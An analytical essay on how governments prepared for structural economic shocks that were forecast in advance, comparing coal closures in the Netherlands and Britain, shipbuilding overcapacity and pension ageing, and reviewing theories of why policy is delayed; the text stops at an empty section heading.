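# How governments handled structural shocks that were forecast years in advance

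## What counts as a forecast structural shock, and how to measure preparation

Some large economic losses arrive with years of warning. Oil and gas were replacing coal in Western Europe long before the last pits shut. Shipbuilding countries in Europe and Asia had more shipyards than world orders could keep busy. Statistical offices can estimate how many people will reach pension age in twenty years because those people are already alive. Some governments responded to such warnings by closing an industry on a schedule, some paid to keep it running, and others waited until firms failed and then compensated the people who had lost their jobs. Comparing these responses requires consistent definitions.

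A *structural shock* is a lasting fall in demand for an industry's output or workers, or a lasting rise in a public cost, that the next economic upturn will not reverse. In a recession, by contrast, a steelworks lays people off and, if it survives, hires again when orders return. Dutch coal mines lost their market during a boom, so a stronger boom would not have saved them. *De liquidatie van de kolenmijnbouw in Limburg* (Molkenboer 1971), an account by a senior official of the economics ministry, put domestic coal at 54 per cent of the country's energy supply in 1950 and 15.5 per cent in 1965. Total energy use more than doubled over the same period.

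The definition refers to the output of a particular industry, not to a product in general. After the oil crisis of 1973, the Netherlands went back to burning coal. *Coal mining in the Netherlands* (de Jong, 2004) reports that by 2002 the country used about 12 million tonnes a year, roughly what its own mines had produced annually until 1967. Yet no mine reopened, and demand for coal had recovered without any recovery in demand for coal from Limburg, the southern province where all the Dutch mines lay.

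A natural disaster differs from a structural shock in what it destroys. A flood can wreck a shipyard without affecting its orders, so rebuilding makes sense. After a structural shock, the yard is undamaged but the orders are gone, so restoring the old business would achieve little. The timing of a disaster is also hard to predict. An engineer may know that a river floods about once in fifty years but not when it will flood next.

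A surprise is a loss that no credible published source had warned of, even if it proves lasting. The decline of Polish and Czech coal nearly fits this definition. *Lessons from previous 'Coal Transitions'* (Caldecott, Sartor and Spencer, 2017) compares coal's decline in six countries and dates the main losses in these two from 1990, in the wake of the Soviet collapse. The fall in demand was structural, but the governments had almost no warning of it.

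Pensions fall under the other half of the definition, a lasting rise in a public cost. Unlike a mine closure, this shock has no final date. The cost grows as the population ages, and someone has to cover it through higher contributions, lower benefits or later retirement.

### Lead time, decision lag and notice

Three dates describe how early a government acted: the first credible published forecast, the binding decision, and the main losses. *Lead time* is the number of years from the forecast to the main losses. *Decision lag* is the part of the lead time that passes before the government makes a binding decision. *Notice* is the part left between that decision and the losses. It follows that

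lead time = decision lag + notice.

By definition, for a given lead time, each year a government delays its decision gives workers and towns one year less notice. A government can lengthen the lead time only by getting an earlier forecast or by slowing the losses, usually with subsidies. If it decides only after the losses have happened, the decision lag takes up the whole lead time and the notice is zero.

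The closure of the Dutch coal mines is a simple example. De Jong records that the market for industrial coal had been shrinking since 1958. The government announced its closure policy in December 1965. The last mine shut on 31 December 1974, according to Canon van Nederland's *Coal and gas*. If we provisionally take 1958 as the year of the forecast, then in calendar years the decision lag was 7 (1958 to 1965), the notice was 9 (1965 to 1974), and the lead time was 16 (1958 to 1974).

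The nine-year figure overstates the notice most miners had, because it runs to the industry's last day. Jochems reports in *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel de periode 1965-1970* that the programmed reductions began in July 1965 and ran at 6,000 men a year, and that by mid-1970 some 30,000 had left an industry of about 45,000. At that rate, half the jobs had gone by the spring of 1969, a little over three years after the announcement.

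The date of the decision is also unclear. De Jong writes that the government decided in 1965 to close all the mines. Paumen (1993), in *De laatste gang*, a history of the European miner, writes that the minister spoke that December of contraction and expressly not of total closure. Hellemans (1971), a director of the state-owned mining company, helps to reconcile the two accounts in *Het gecoordineerde personeelsafvloeiingsbeleid voor de nog resterende jaren van het mijnsluitingsproces*. He recalled that the 1965 memorandum provided for the loss of about 12,000 jobs in three to four years. Further closure decisions followed in 1967, and a second memorandum in 1969 set policy for the remaining five or six years. December 1965 is a fair date for the government's commitment to shrink the industry, but it is too early to count as notice for a miner whose own pit got a closing date only later.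 Anyone giving a figure for notice should therefore say whose notice it is.

### Preparation and relief

*Preparation* means measures that a government decides before the losses occur, and *relief* means those it decides afterwards. The instruments can be identical. Wong, Röser and Maxwell, in *Coal phase-out and just transitions*, found that European countries relied on early retirement both in fast, unplanned closures and in slower, planned ones. One form is an early-retirement bridge, an income that older displaced workers receive until their ordinary pension begins. (A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because a workplace closes or shrinks.) If parliament approves the bridge while the mine is still working, a 48-year-old miner can plan around it, and so can the employer deciding whom to retrain first. If ministers improvise the same payment in the month of the closure, the miner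 still gets the money but has had no chance to plan around it.

Relief can be substantial without addressing the main problem. Coal Transitions' *Coal Transition in the United Kingdom* reports that British miners had redundancy payments, welfare benefits, early access to pensions and careers advice, most of which counts as relief in the terms used here. But it identifies replacing the lost jobs as the big problem for mining communities. Large closures came in the early and middle 1980s, and Caldecott and colleagues found no significant investment in regenerating the coalfields until the 1990s, and in particular until the change of government in 1997.

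Three tests help to tell whether a government prepared:

1. Did it make a binding decision before the losses?
2. Did it commit money?
3. Did the people affected have somewhere to go?

A decision is binding if reversing it takes a formal act, such as repealing a law or breaking a signed agreement. A speech about the need for change does not qualify, nor does a commission's report that nobody has adopted. The Dutch memoranda are a borderline case. They were policy papers, but according to Molkenboer, parliament and the organisations involved accepted them as the guideline for long-term policy, which seems enough to count them as binding.

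A financial commitment counts as preparation if the money is for the transition and would still be available if the firm failed. Governments often spend heavily on a declining industry without preparing anyone for its end. Caldecott and colleagues report that Spain spent an estimated 22 billion euros between 1992 and 2014 just on keeping its mines profitable. Spending of that kind doesn't count, however large it is. Nor does a promise from a payer that may fail before it can keep it. In the United States, 25 mining companies went bankrupt during the decline of Appalachian coal, and when a company goes bankrupt its workers can lose health cover and pension funds along with their jobs.

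"Somewhere to go" can mean another job, training that leads to one, or a secure income until the pension starts. According to Jochems, the Dutch mines came to follow a rule that met this test, under which no one would be released unless they had suitable alternative work or qualified for early retirement. The kind of destination is worth recording separately, because an early pension counts as somewhere to go but can cost the state far more than a new job. Former Spanish miners left the workforce at 44 on average. Caldecott and colleagues roughly estimate that a miner who retires at that age for lack of other work costs the state about 454,000 euros more before normal retirement age than one who finds a new job.

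Counting only the displaced workers can also hide unemployment among other people in the region. Caldecott and colleagues quote the British case study's point that an ex-miner who finds work in a town short of jobs often does so at the expense of another local jobseeker. The miner is recorded as a success, but someone else goes without work, perhaps the miner's own son or daughter. Across the former British coalfields there were only 50 jobs for every 100 residents of working age in 2012. Answering the third question properly requires looking at the number of jobs in the region as well as what happened to the mine's workers.

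The tests deliberately exclude outcomes. If "prepared" meant "ended up with low unemployment", the claim that preparation lowers unemployment would be true by definition. A government may pass all three tests and its region may still struggle. Wong and colleagues find that former coal regions in Europe still trail national figures for health, growth and employment.

### Guarding against hindsight

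Not everyone in the late 1950s foresaw the end of Dutch coal, though it seems obvious looking back from 1974. In 1958 the head of the State Mines pointed to the industry's worrying condition. A year later the company's head of information published a book saying that three of its mines would certainly keep working into the twenty-first century. Paumen recounts both statements. A historian who quotes only the first will conclude that the government ignored a clear warning for seven years.

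A shock counts as forecast only if a document of the time said that it was coming. A falling market is evidence from which somebody could have made a forecast, so 1958 is a generous starting date for the worked example. One later candidate is 1962, when the European Coal and Steel Community published an official study of long-term energy prospects, *Etudes sur les perspectives energetiques a long terme*. Another is 1963, when the Peel Commission, which the economics minister had set up in 1952 to advise on opening a new coalfield in the north of Limburg, reported that conditions did not favour continuing the project (van Tongeren, *Hernieuwde belangstelling voor kolen*, 1989). Van Tongeren treats the halt to the new mine as the forerunner of the closure decision, but the commission was judging whether to dig new pits, and it is a further step to conclude that the old ones should shut.

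Using 1963 as the forecast date reduces the Dutch decision lag from seven years to two and the lead time from sixteen years to eleven, but the notice stays at nine years. Comparisons of notice between countries are therefore safer than comparisons of delay, because they do not depend on establishing who first saw the shock coming.

A study also has to include failed forecasts. If officials publish ten credible warnings of industrial collapse and four come true, someone who studies only those four will find that the forecasters were always right and that waiting was always a mistake. But ministers would have received all ten warnings, and acting on every one would have meant winding down six industries that had a future. The confident prediction of 1959 should be included too, as a failed forecast of survival. Even a sound forecast can be wrong about the speed of change, as the Dutch one was,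 because coal lost its market faster than the planners of 1965 had assumed.

### The record in six coal countries

Caldecott and colleagues commissioned case studies of six earlier declines to find lessons for countries that now have to give up coal because of climate change. Outside the Netherlands, they saw "very limited actual anticipation, strategy and proactive management". Their overview gives periods and job numbers but no forecast dates. In the table, a dash marks a date missing from the overview. The Dutch dates come from the sources already discussed.

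| Coal industry | Forecast | Binding decision | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1958 to 1963, depending on the document | December 1965, extended in 1967 and 1969 | 1965–1974: about 45,000 mining jobs, to none |
| Britain | – | 1980s, when government support ended | 1980–1990: 237,000 jobs to 49,000 |
| Poland | – | – | 1990–1999: 380,000 to 150,000 |
| Czech Republic | – | – | 1990–2000: 160,000 to 60,000 |
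| Spain | – | – | 1993–2014: 32,000 to 3,715 |
| United States | – | – | 1980–2015: 220,000 to 65,000 |

A dash does not prove that nobody made a forecast. Checking would require searching old reports, as the Dutch case allows. For the Netherlands, Caldecott and colleagues give a loss of about 75,000 jobs, which is more than the mines employed in 1965. Their figure most likely includes suppliers, since Paumen counts about 45,000 jobs in the mines and another 35,000 in firms that served them.

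A long decline does not in itself amount to advance notice, because without a decision it can be just a series of short emergencies. Spanish coal took two decades to lose nearly nine-tenths of its jobs, and American coal took 35 years to lose about 70 per cent. Both declines lasted far longer than the Dutch closure, yet neither counts among the anticipated cases.

Caldecott and colleagues conclude that results were better the earlier workers, companies and regions accepted the change and began to prepare. This is plausible, and the damage in the unprepared regions supports it, but only one of the six cases was well prepared, so the comparison is weak evidence. They concede that they cannot say systematically which policies work, because there was so little policy to study. The Dutch also had an unusually believable forecast, since everyone could see that natural gas had arrived. All six countries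 lost most or much of their coal employment, so the sample includes no region that was warned of a decline and then avoided it.

Other reviews add less independent support than their number suggests. Godinho's *Ensuring a Just Transition*, which covers Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, finds a good degree of agreement in the literature on the broad lessons. But SEI's *navigating coal mining closure and societal change* (2019) cautions that the research on past transitions rests on a few examples from coal, mostly in high-income countries. Studies that draw on the same few coalfields will tend to agree. Shipyards and pension systems offer a partial check, because their losses had different causes and fell on different people.

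## Judging how much a forecast tells a government

A forecast of a structural shock can cover the direction of the change, its size, its date and the places it will hit, and forecasters are often sure of one of these while guessing at another. Governments need each for different decisions. Direction alone was enough for the Dutch to abandon a new coalfield in the early 1960s. A budget for redundancy pay depends on the size of the loss, an early-retirement bridge depends on the date, and the location of a retraining centre depends on which towns will lose work.

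| Case | Direction | Size | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch coal, 1965 | Clear | Too low | Too late | Certain, since all the mines were in Limburg |
| British coal, 1967 | Clear | Good for demand, poor for jobs | Estimates for 1970 and 1975, none for 1980 | Rough regional estimates |
| Ships, 1976–1977 | Clear | Good | Roughly right | Regions at risk, but not yards |
| Public pensions | Clear | Good for pensioner numbers, poor for cost | Good, since it follows from birth dates | Matters little, since the whole country pays |

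### British coal and the forecasts of 1967

British planners spent most of the 1950s expecting demand for coal to grow. The plan of 1950 forecast demand of 240 million tons a year for 1961 to 1965, but actual demand was 190 to 197 million. Margaret Thatcher, then in opposition, reviewed this record in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1967). Sales began to fall in 1957, but people blamed a mild winter or the economy, and planners recognised a change of trend only in 1959. Even in 1965 the government expected consumption of 170 to 180 million tons in 1970, an estimate that the minister of power, Richard Marsh, had abandoned by the time of a Commons exchange two years later (Hansard, 1967). These errors hurt miners because, Marsh told the Commons, past governments had based their social measures on inflated estimates of demand and so had always underestimated the problem.

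In November 1967 Marsh published a white paper, *Fuel Policy*, that forecast a steep decline for coal. Seven years later another government adopted the *Plan for Coal*, an investment programme drawn up by the National Coal Board, the state corporation that ran the mines. The table compares both with what happened. The job forecasts come from Marsh's written answer in Hansard (1967), and the job counts from Hansard's *Coal industry*. Consumption figures for 1970 and 1975 come from the Digest of UK Energy Statistics' *Long term trends* (2012), converted from tonnes to imperial tons, which are 1.6 per cent heavier. The fair comparison for the 1985 targets is 1983, because the miners' strike of 1984–85 distorted the figures for later years.

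| Measure | 1967 white paper | 1974 Plan for Coal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal used at home, 1970 | 152 million tons | – | 154 million |
| Coal used at home, 1975 | 118 million tons | – | 118 million |
| Mining jobs, 1970 | 295,000 | – | 305,100 |
| Mining jobs, 1975 | 190,000 | – | 246,000 |
| Mining jobs, 1980 | No figure | – | 232,500 |
| Coal demand, 1985 | – | 150 million tons | 111 million in 1983 |
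| Coal output, 1985 | – | 135 million tons | 121 million in 1982–83 |

The demand forecast for 1975 was almost exactly right, but several assumptions behind it were wrong. The ministry had assumed that oil would stay competitive with coal, as a sceptical MP pointed out in Hansard (1968), but by 1975 the oil price had risen sharply. It had expected nuclear and hydro power to supply 10 per cent of the country's fuel, according to the Lords debate in Hansard (1967), but they supplied about 4 per cent. Natural gas did better than expected, and total energy use seems to have been lower than expected. These errors happened to cancel out, so the result is weak evidence that the ministry understood the market.

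The 1970 figure was also partly a target. Marsh described it as the fastest decline the country could manage socially, and asked Parliament to pay for power stations and gasworks to burn about 6 million extra tons a year. The planned loss of 35,000 men a year had a similar origin, since the Coal Board had advised that this rate "would be manageable", according to Marsh in Hansard (1968). A forecast will tend to look accurate if the government is paying to make it come true. The main published alternative still did worse. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, favoured a policy that gave coal 144 million tons in 1975, according to an MP's speech in Hansard (1969).

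The ministry's forecast of mining jobs was close for 1970 but 56,000 too low for 1975, because it overestimated productivity. The white paper's total for 1975 was 120 million tons, including exports. For 190,000 men to produce that much, each would have had to mine about 630 tons a year, or somewhat less if the total included opencast coal. Collieries produced 475 tonnes a man in 1974–75 and 449 in 1978–79, according to official figures in Hansard's *Coal mining*. Forecasting demand for miners requires a guess about technology as well as a forecast of demand for coal.

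Marsh refused to give a figure for 1980, saying that "no one knows what the position will be". A rumoured figure for that year, 80 million tons mined by about 65,000 men, was going round Parliament. According to Hansard (1967), a junior minister calculated that each man would have to produce 120 hundredweight of coal per shift. Miners were then producing under 37. Hansard (1981) records that the country mined 130 million tonnes in 1980, with more than three times the rumoured workforce. Marsh's refusal was sound forecasting, but it left a 40-year-old miner with no official view of the industry's prospects for the second half of his working life.

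The ministry knew less about where jobs would be lost. It expected South Wales to lose about 5,000 men a year up to 1970–71 (Hansard, 1967), and Thatcher observed that the unprofitable pits tended to be in areas where unemployment was already high. This was enough to direct regional aid, but not to warn a particular village.

### How dear oil made the decline look wrong

In October 1973 the oil-exporting countries cut production and raised their prices. The case for shrinking the coal industry had rested on cheap oil, so it was reasonable to think it no longer held. Coal had also been getting scarcer before the shock, with stocks falling from 44 million tonnes in 1968 to 21 million within two years (Department of Energy and Climate Change, *60th Anniversary Digest of United Kingdom Energy Statistics*, 2009). In June 1974 the government accepted the Plan for Coal, with some £600 million of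 new investment up to 1985 (Hansard, 1974). By November ministers were promising an efficient coal industry "an assured long-term future" (Hansard, 1974).

Anyone who checked the 1967 forecast of mining jobs in the late 1970s would have concluded that it was too pessimistic. Coal consumption rose from 120 million tonnes in 1975 to almost 130 million in 1979. Mining lost only 13,500 jobs between 1975 and 1980, compared with 114,300 between 1967 and 1970.

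The planners of 1974 missed that customers leaving oil did not have to come back to coal. They could switch to North Sea gas or use less energy. Between 1972 and 1979, oil's share of British fuel consumption fell from 47.5 to 39.5 per cent and natural gas rose from 12.3 to 20.2 per cent, while coal slipped from 36.4 to 35.5 per cent. *British Coal* (1989), a retrospective article from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, also concluded that Britain became less dependent on oil, but not mainly because demand for coal revived.

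After the second oil shock, in 1979, total energy use fell again and the surplus became visible. Coal stocks rose from 28 million tonnes in spring 1980 to 53 million three years later, according to a briefing for the prime minister (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Coal*, 1983). The plan had also assumed that productivity would rise by 4 per cent a year and that 3 to 4 million tonnes of capacity would close annually. A government note written during the strike put the actual productivity gain at 4.7 per cent over ten years and closures at 1 to 2 million tons a year (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Plan for Coal*, 1984). The government was a party to that dispute, but the official productivity series for the 1970s also shows slower growth than the plan assumed.

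The 1967 forecast put mining employment at 190,000 in 1975. Employment had dropped below that level by 1983, so the forecast was right about direction but up to eight years early about jobs. The 1974 plan got the direction wrong, which was the more expensive mistake, because the Coal Board invested about £4.6 billion at the prices of the time between 1974 and 1983. Some of that money paid for efficient new capacity, such as the Selby coalfield in Yorkshire, but most of the old capacity stayed open, which left more to close in the 1980s.

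### Ships: a surprise followed by a forecast

Shipyards in Europe and Japan expanded because they expected the growth of the 1960s to continue. The oil shock then cut orders, above all for tankers. Judging by their investment plans, the yards did not expect this, and it would be unfair to blame governments for not preparing for it in 1972.

The surplus that followed is a different matter. A ship takes years to get from order to delivery, so yards stayed busy on old contracts after new ones had dried up. World output peaked in 1975 at about 36 million gross tons (a measure of a ship's internal volume) and was about 12 million in 1979. A slightly different series in Maritime Reporter's *World Shipbuilding* (1986) shows both orders and completions:

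| Year | New orders (million gross tons) | Completions (million gross tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.8 | 34.2 |
| 1976 | 12.9 | 33.9 |
| 1977 | 11.1 | 27.5 |
| 1978 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| 1979 | 16.8 | 14.3 |

In 1976 the yards finished more than two and a half times as much as they sold. A forecaster could see from the order book that output would fall, without needing a theory of the world economy.

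Several bodies foresaw the overcapacity in shipbuilding. In May 1976 the shipbuilding countries in the OECD agreed on a general guideline for reducing capacity. That December the London consultancy Drewry forecast surpluses for 1980 and 1985 in *Support for the World Shipbuilding Industry* (1976), and concluded that without further substantial cuts the industry would depend permanently on government support. The CIA's *World Shipbuilding Facing Up to Overcapacity* (1977) went further, predicting that output would fall to about a third of its 1975 peak by the early 1980s. Output was close to that level by 1979. The report also predicted that West European yards would suffer most, because Japanese builders had a 30 per cent cost advantage and South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil were emerging as competitors. A minister in Stockholm or London could learn from this that the national industry was in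 danger, but not which yards to save, such as whether to choose the one in Malmö or the one in Gothenburg.

If the forecast is dated to 1976, shipbuilding had about three years' warning, far less than coal had. Like coal, shipbuilding also appeared to recover for a time. New orders doubled in 1979, and a government that wanted to believe in a recovery could cite that as evidence.

### Pensions: what birth dates can and cannot tell

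A statistical office projects how many people will turn 65 in 2046 by counting those who are about 45 now, subtracting those likely to die before then and adjusting for migration. Neither correction is usually large enough to change whether the number rises or falls. Coal and shipping forecasters never had such a good starting point.

The cost is much harder to project. In a pay-as-you-go system, where today's workers pay for today's pensions, the contribution rate needed to balance the books is

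contribution rate = (pensioners × average pension) ÷ (workers × average wage).

Suppose a country has 30 pensioners for every 100 workers and the average pension is 40 per cent of the average wage. The rate required to fund the pensions is then 12 per cent of wages. If ageing raises the number of pensioners to 40, the rate rises to 16 per cent. If low birth rates also cut the number of workers to 90, it rises to nearly 18 per cent.

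Births in the next few years will hardly affect the size of the workforce in twenty years, but will greatly affect it in forty. The longer people live, the more of them are drawing a pension at any one time. Migration can change the number of workers within a few years. Wage growth raises contributions at once, but its effect on pensions depends on whether the law ties them to wages or to prices.

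Britain's population projections from the mid-1960s were more reliable for pensioners than for workers. Births were then at a post-war high of about a million a year, and official demographers, assuming that high fertility would last, projected a population of about 75 million by 2000. Births fell sharply instead, and the actual figure was about 59 million. This error didn't affect the projected number of pensioners, because everyone who would be over 65 in 2000 was already at least 30 when the demographers made the projections. But it inflated the number of people expected to support them, so a pension planner who relied on the projections would have underestimated the burden on each worker.

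### Who has to publish, and who has to answer

The British coal forecasts came from a ministry with a stake in the result. The Ministry of Power set fuel policy and oversaw the Coal Board, and it kept the proceedings of its 1967 forecasting conference confidential. It published the white paper, but nothing obliged it to publish the next one. Parliament could make ministers reply to questions but could not make them give the figures. When an MP asked in 1971 how the forecast for 1975 had changed, the minister replied that "any specific output figure could be misleading" (Hansard, 1971). Another department said its officials kept their energy estimates under continuous review, but it declined to give them (Hansard, *Fuel and power industries*).

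The 1974 review had a more basic defect, which was that everyone running it wanted a larger coal industry. The energy secretary conducted it jointly with the Coal Board and three unions, and told the Commons that its aim was to give the industry "a new status, perspective and security" (Hansard, 1974). The review concluded that the industry should grow. When asked about individual coalfields, a minister said that no detailed breakdown was available (Hansard, 1974). An outside body, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, identified over-capacity and high-cost pits as the Coal Board's central problems in a report of June 1983 (summarised in Hansard, 1983), when surplus coal was already piling up.

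The industry's own forecasts can be just as contested. At an OECD meeting around 2000, South Korea's estimate of future demand for ships was 10 per cent above those of Japan and Europe, according to The Motor Ship's *OECD members disagree on over-capacity problem*. Its estimate of existing capacity was also 20 per cent higher than theirs. In response, the OECD threatened to compile its own numbers.

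Japan's arrangement in the 1970s worked better, at least in getting a response. An advisory council on shipping and shipbuilding reported to the transport minister on future demand, and the minister responded by limiting operating hours to about 70 per cent of the standard level for 1977 and 65 per cent for 1978, according to the Japanese transport ministry's *Chapter 5 Changes in International Environment and Transport*.

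Pension systems can go further by legally requiring an actuary to report on a fixed schedule, whether or not the government wants to hear the result. In such a report in 1995, Canada's chief actuary warned that the national pension fund was heading for exhaustion. Canadian law also required federal and provincial finance ministers to review contribution rates at set intervals, so they already had a date by which to consider the warning.

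These cases don't show that independent forecasters are more accurate. The ministry that forecast coal demand in 1967 had a stake in the result and still got it right, while demographers in the 1960s, who had no such stake, were wrong by 16 million people. A regular duty to publish does, however, bring errors to light sooner. If the energy department had been required to publish a comparison of the Plan for Coal with actual sales every three years, the gap would have been on the record by 1977, when its ministers were still telling Parliament that the plan aimed at 135 million tons (Hansard, 1977).

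## Why governments delay when the forecast is accepted

A duty to publish a forecast does not oblige anyone to act on it. Scholars have variously blamed the delay on voters who do not reward prevention, workers who cannot tell whether they will lose out, interest groups that hold out for a better deal, and governments that lack the means to invest in the future, though the delay may also be sensible.

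### Voters who reward relief

According to the electoral explanation, politicians want to win the next election, and voters reward them for help after a loss but not for preventing one. If this is right, a minister wins more votes by compensating the victims of a closure than by spending the same money beforehand.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used American floods, storms and droughts to test the premises about voters. They compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in more than 3,000 counties with the vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. The analysis adjusted for the national swing and compared each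 county with itself at different elections, so the result could not come from some counties always flooding or always voting Republican.

When disaster relief in a county over the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

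The neglected preparedness spending seems to have been better value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. One per cent of the spending was $6.7 million, and 0.105 per cent of the damage (about $47 billion a cycle) was $49.4 million, so a dollar saved about $7.37 in that cycle. They put the total at about $15 when they included later cycles, with 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with first-cycle savings of anything from about $1.60 to $13. An extra dollar would also probably save less than the average one, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

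The paper's results do not show that voters have short memories, despite its title, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. The form of the help mattered more than its timing. Payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris for a town, won none. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show how voters would respond to a personal payment promised in advance. Preparation for mine and shipyard closures often takes this form, as redundancy pay or as income until retirement. A government may therefore win more votes by preparing for a mine closure than by building a levee, at least in mining towns.

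Voters may also reward prevention if they notice it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local projects, with substantial public involvement. Between 1996 and 2000 the swing to the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points better in these communities than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive. Public attention can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, a steep fall even allowing for the stricter question.

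### Impatience, distrust or self-interest

In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) told Americans in a short brief that Social Security, the national pension system, would eventually run short of money and need large tax rises and benefit cuts. A reform requiring a smaller sacrifice now would avoid them. The researchers randomly varied how far off the shortfall was. Support for the reform was nearly 20 per cent higher when the shortfall was five years away than when it was forty, according to their plain-language summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013).

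There was little sign that impatience explained the gap. People doubted they would ever see the benefit, because the plan might fail or later politicians might spend the money on something else.

The evidence for distrust of politicians as an explanation is somewhat fragile. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) reported on the first 1,067 respondents. Those who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money were 18.4 points less willing, on a 100-point scale, to pay for the reform when the wait was forty years rather than five. Among the others, timing made no detectable difference. But only one of the three questions about trust produced this pattern, and it was clear only when the researchers asked about paying for the reform, not just supporting it. The 18.4-point figure also excludes everyone who had read a reassurance that the plan would work. The 2012 article added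 a second wave of interviews and reached the same conclusion.

Results from other countries are mixed. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) found that support for policies to limit global warming or public debt strongly reflected political trust in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, but in a Finnish experiment trust did not change how people responded to a delay. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between imaginary life-saving policies. They preferred earlier benefits but cared more about the number of lives saved, and they did not especially favour benefits that would arrive before their own deaths. This is further evidence against selfish impatience, although respondents gave up nothing by making these choices.

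Voters can also favour delay out of self-interest. Boskin, Perez and Bennett (2019), in *The Political Economy of Social Security Reform*, calculated which reforms would win if everyone voted for their own financial advantage. Under the existing, unsustainable rules, fewer than 10 per cent of voters would pay more in future contributions than they would receive in benefits. Delayed reforms were often more popular. A 60-year-old who trusts the government completely may still prefer it to wait ten years before raising contributions.

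The remedy depends on which account is right. If distrust is the obstacle, a government can try to make its promise harder to break. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, found that Americans were more willing to pay taxes that went into a separate fund for a stated purpose. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. Neither measure would do much to persuade the 60-year-old.

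### Losers who cannot be identified

Even voters who trust the government may reject a change that would benefit most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how this can happen when people do not know who will gain and who will lose.

Suppose 100 workers vote on a plan to restructure their industry. Forty are sure to gain 1 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 1 and forty will lose 1, but nobody knows who. Each of the sixty therefore expects

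(20/60 × 1) + (40/60 × −1) = −1/3.

All sixty vote against, and the plan fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had gone ahead, sixty of the hundred workers would have been better off and forty worse off, for a net gain of 20. A second vote, held once everyone knew whether they had gained or lost, would have kept the plan by 60 to 40. The plan fails even if the workers are neither timid nor badly informed, as long as they vote for what they expect to be best for themselves.

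Uncertainty can also help a bad plan to pass. Suppose instead that forty workers are sure to lose 1. Of the other sixty, forty will gain 1 and twenty will lose 1, but none of them knows who will gain. Each of the sixty expects an average gain of a third, so the plan passes, even though it will leave sixty workers worse off. Once the results are clear, the twenty who lost unexpectedly can join the forty original opponents and vote to repeal it. Workers who wrongly reject a good plan never learn that they were wrong, so the bias is towards leaving things alone. Repeal works only if the change can be undone, which is difficult when a closed mine has flooded.

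Promising to compensate the losers may not persuade workers to vote for a change, because the winners can later stop paying. In the original example, the sixty winners could each pay two-thirds of their gain into a fund, which would collect 40 and give each loser 1. If the payments were guaranteed, nobody would lose, each winner would keep a third of their gain, and all 100 should vote yes. But after the change, the winners know who they are and can use their majority to end the payments. Workers who expect this will discount the promise and vote no. The Dutch mines dealt with this problem by promising every miner suitable work or early retirement before anyone knew who would need it.

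A more basic objection is that the example assumes people lose nothing if the government does nothing, which is false after a credible forecast of a structural shock. If each of the sixty believes they will lose a half through inaction, they will vote for a plan with an expected loss of a third. The argument therefore explains delay best while the losses from inaction are distant or easy to doubt. It explains delay less well as those losses approach, but by then the government can give little notice.

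Uncertainty about who will lose explains delay better in some industries than in others. Everyone in Limburg could see that the mines were in trouble, and a miner there had little reason to think his own job would be spared. The shipping forecasts of 1976 and 1977 did not identify the yards that would close, so workers at sound yards had as much reason to be afraid as those at failing ones.

### Groups that wait for each other to pay

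Unions, employers and pensioners' organisations follow policy more closely than most voters do. They may all accept that a deficit must end and still disagree about who should pay. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why are Stabilizations Delayed?*, modelled this as a war of attrition, in which each group waits for another to give in. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Every year of delay costs each group something.
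2. The group that gives in first bears the larger share of the adjustment.
3. No group knows how much delay the others can stand.
4. Nobody can impose a settlement.

Suppose that closing a deficit will cost two groups 100 in total. The group that concedes will pay 70 and its rival 30, so outlasting the rival is worth 40. Each year of stalemate costs each group 5. Waiting another year makes sense if the chance that the rival concedes during that year is more than 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. Both groups can reasonably believe that it is. If the stalemate lasts four years, each group loses 20. The winner then pays 50 in total, the same as an even split would have cost it at the start, and the loser pays 90.

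The third premise is essential because if each side knew how long the other could last, the weaker would see that it was going to lose and would concede at once.

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, looked for these patterns in a large sample of countries with big deficits or high inflation. Governments were more likely to stabilise their economies in a crisis, when they had just taken office, and when they were strong, for example with one party holding a large majority. The theory predicts roughly this, because a crisis makes waiting more harmful and an election can show one side that it is unlikely to outlast the other. But the crisis result is weak evidence for this theory in particular, because a crisis also makes the status quo less attractive to the uncertain workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's argument.

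Inflation and deficits also differ from forecast losses because people are already paying for them. A pension shortfall due in twenty years costs a union or an employers' federation almost nothing today. If a year of stalemate costs each side 1 instead of 5, a 2.5 per cent chance that the other side will concede is enough to justify waiting. The theory therefore predicts longer deadlocks over forecast losses than over present ones, unless a deadline raises the cost of waiting.

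### Governments with the means to invest

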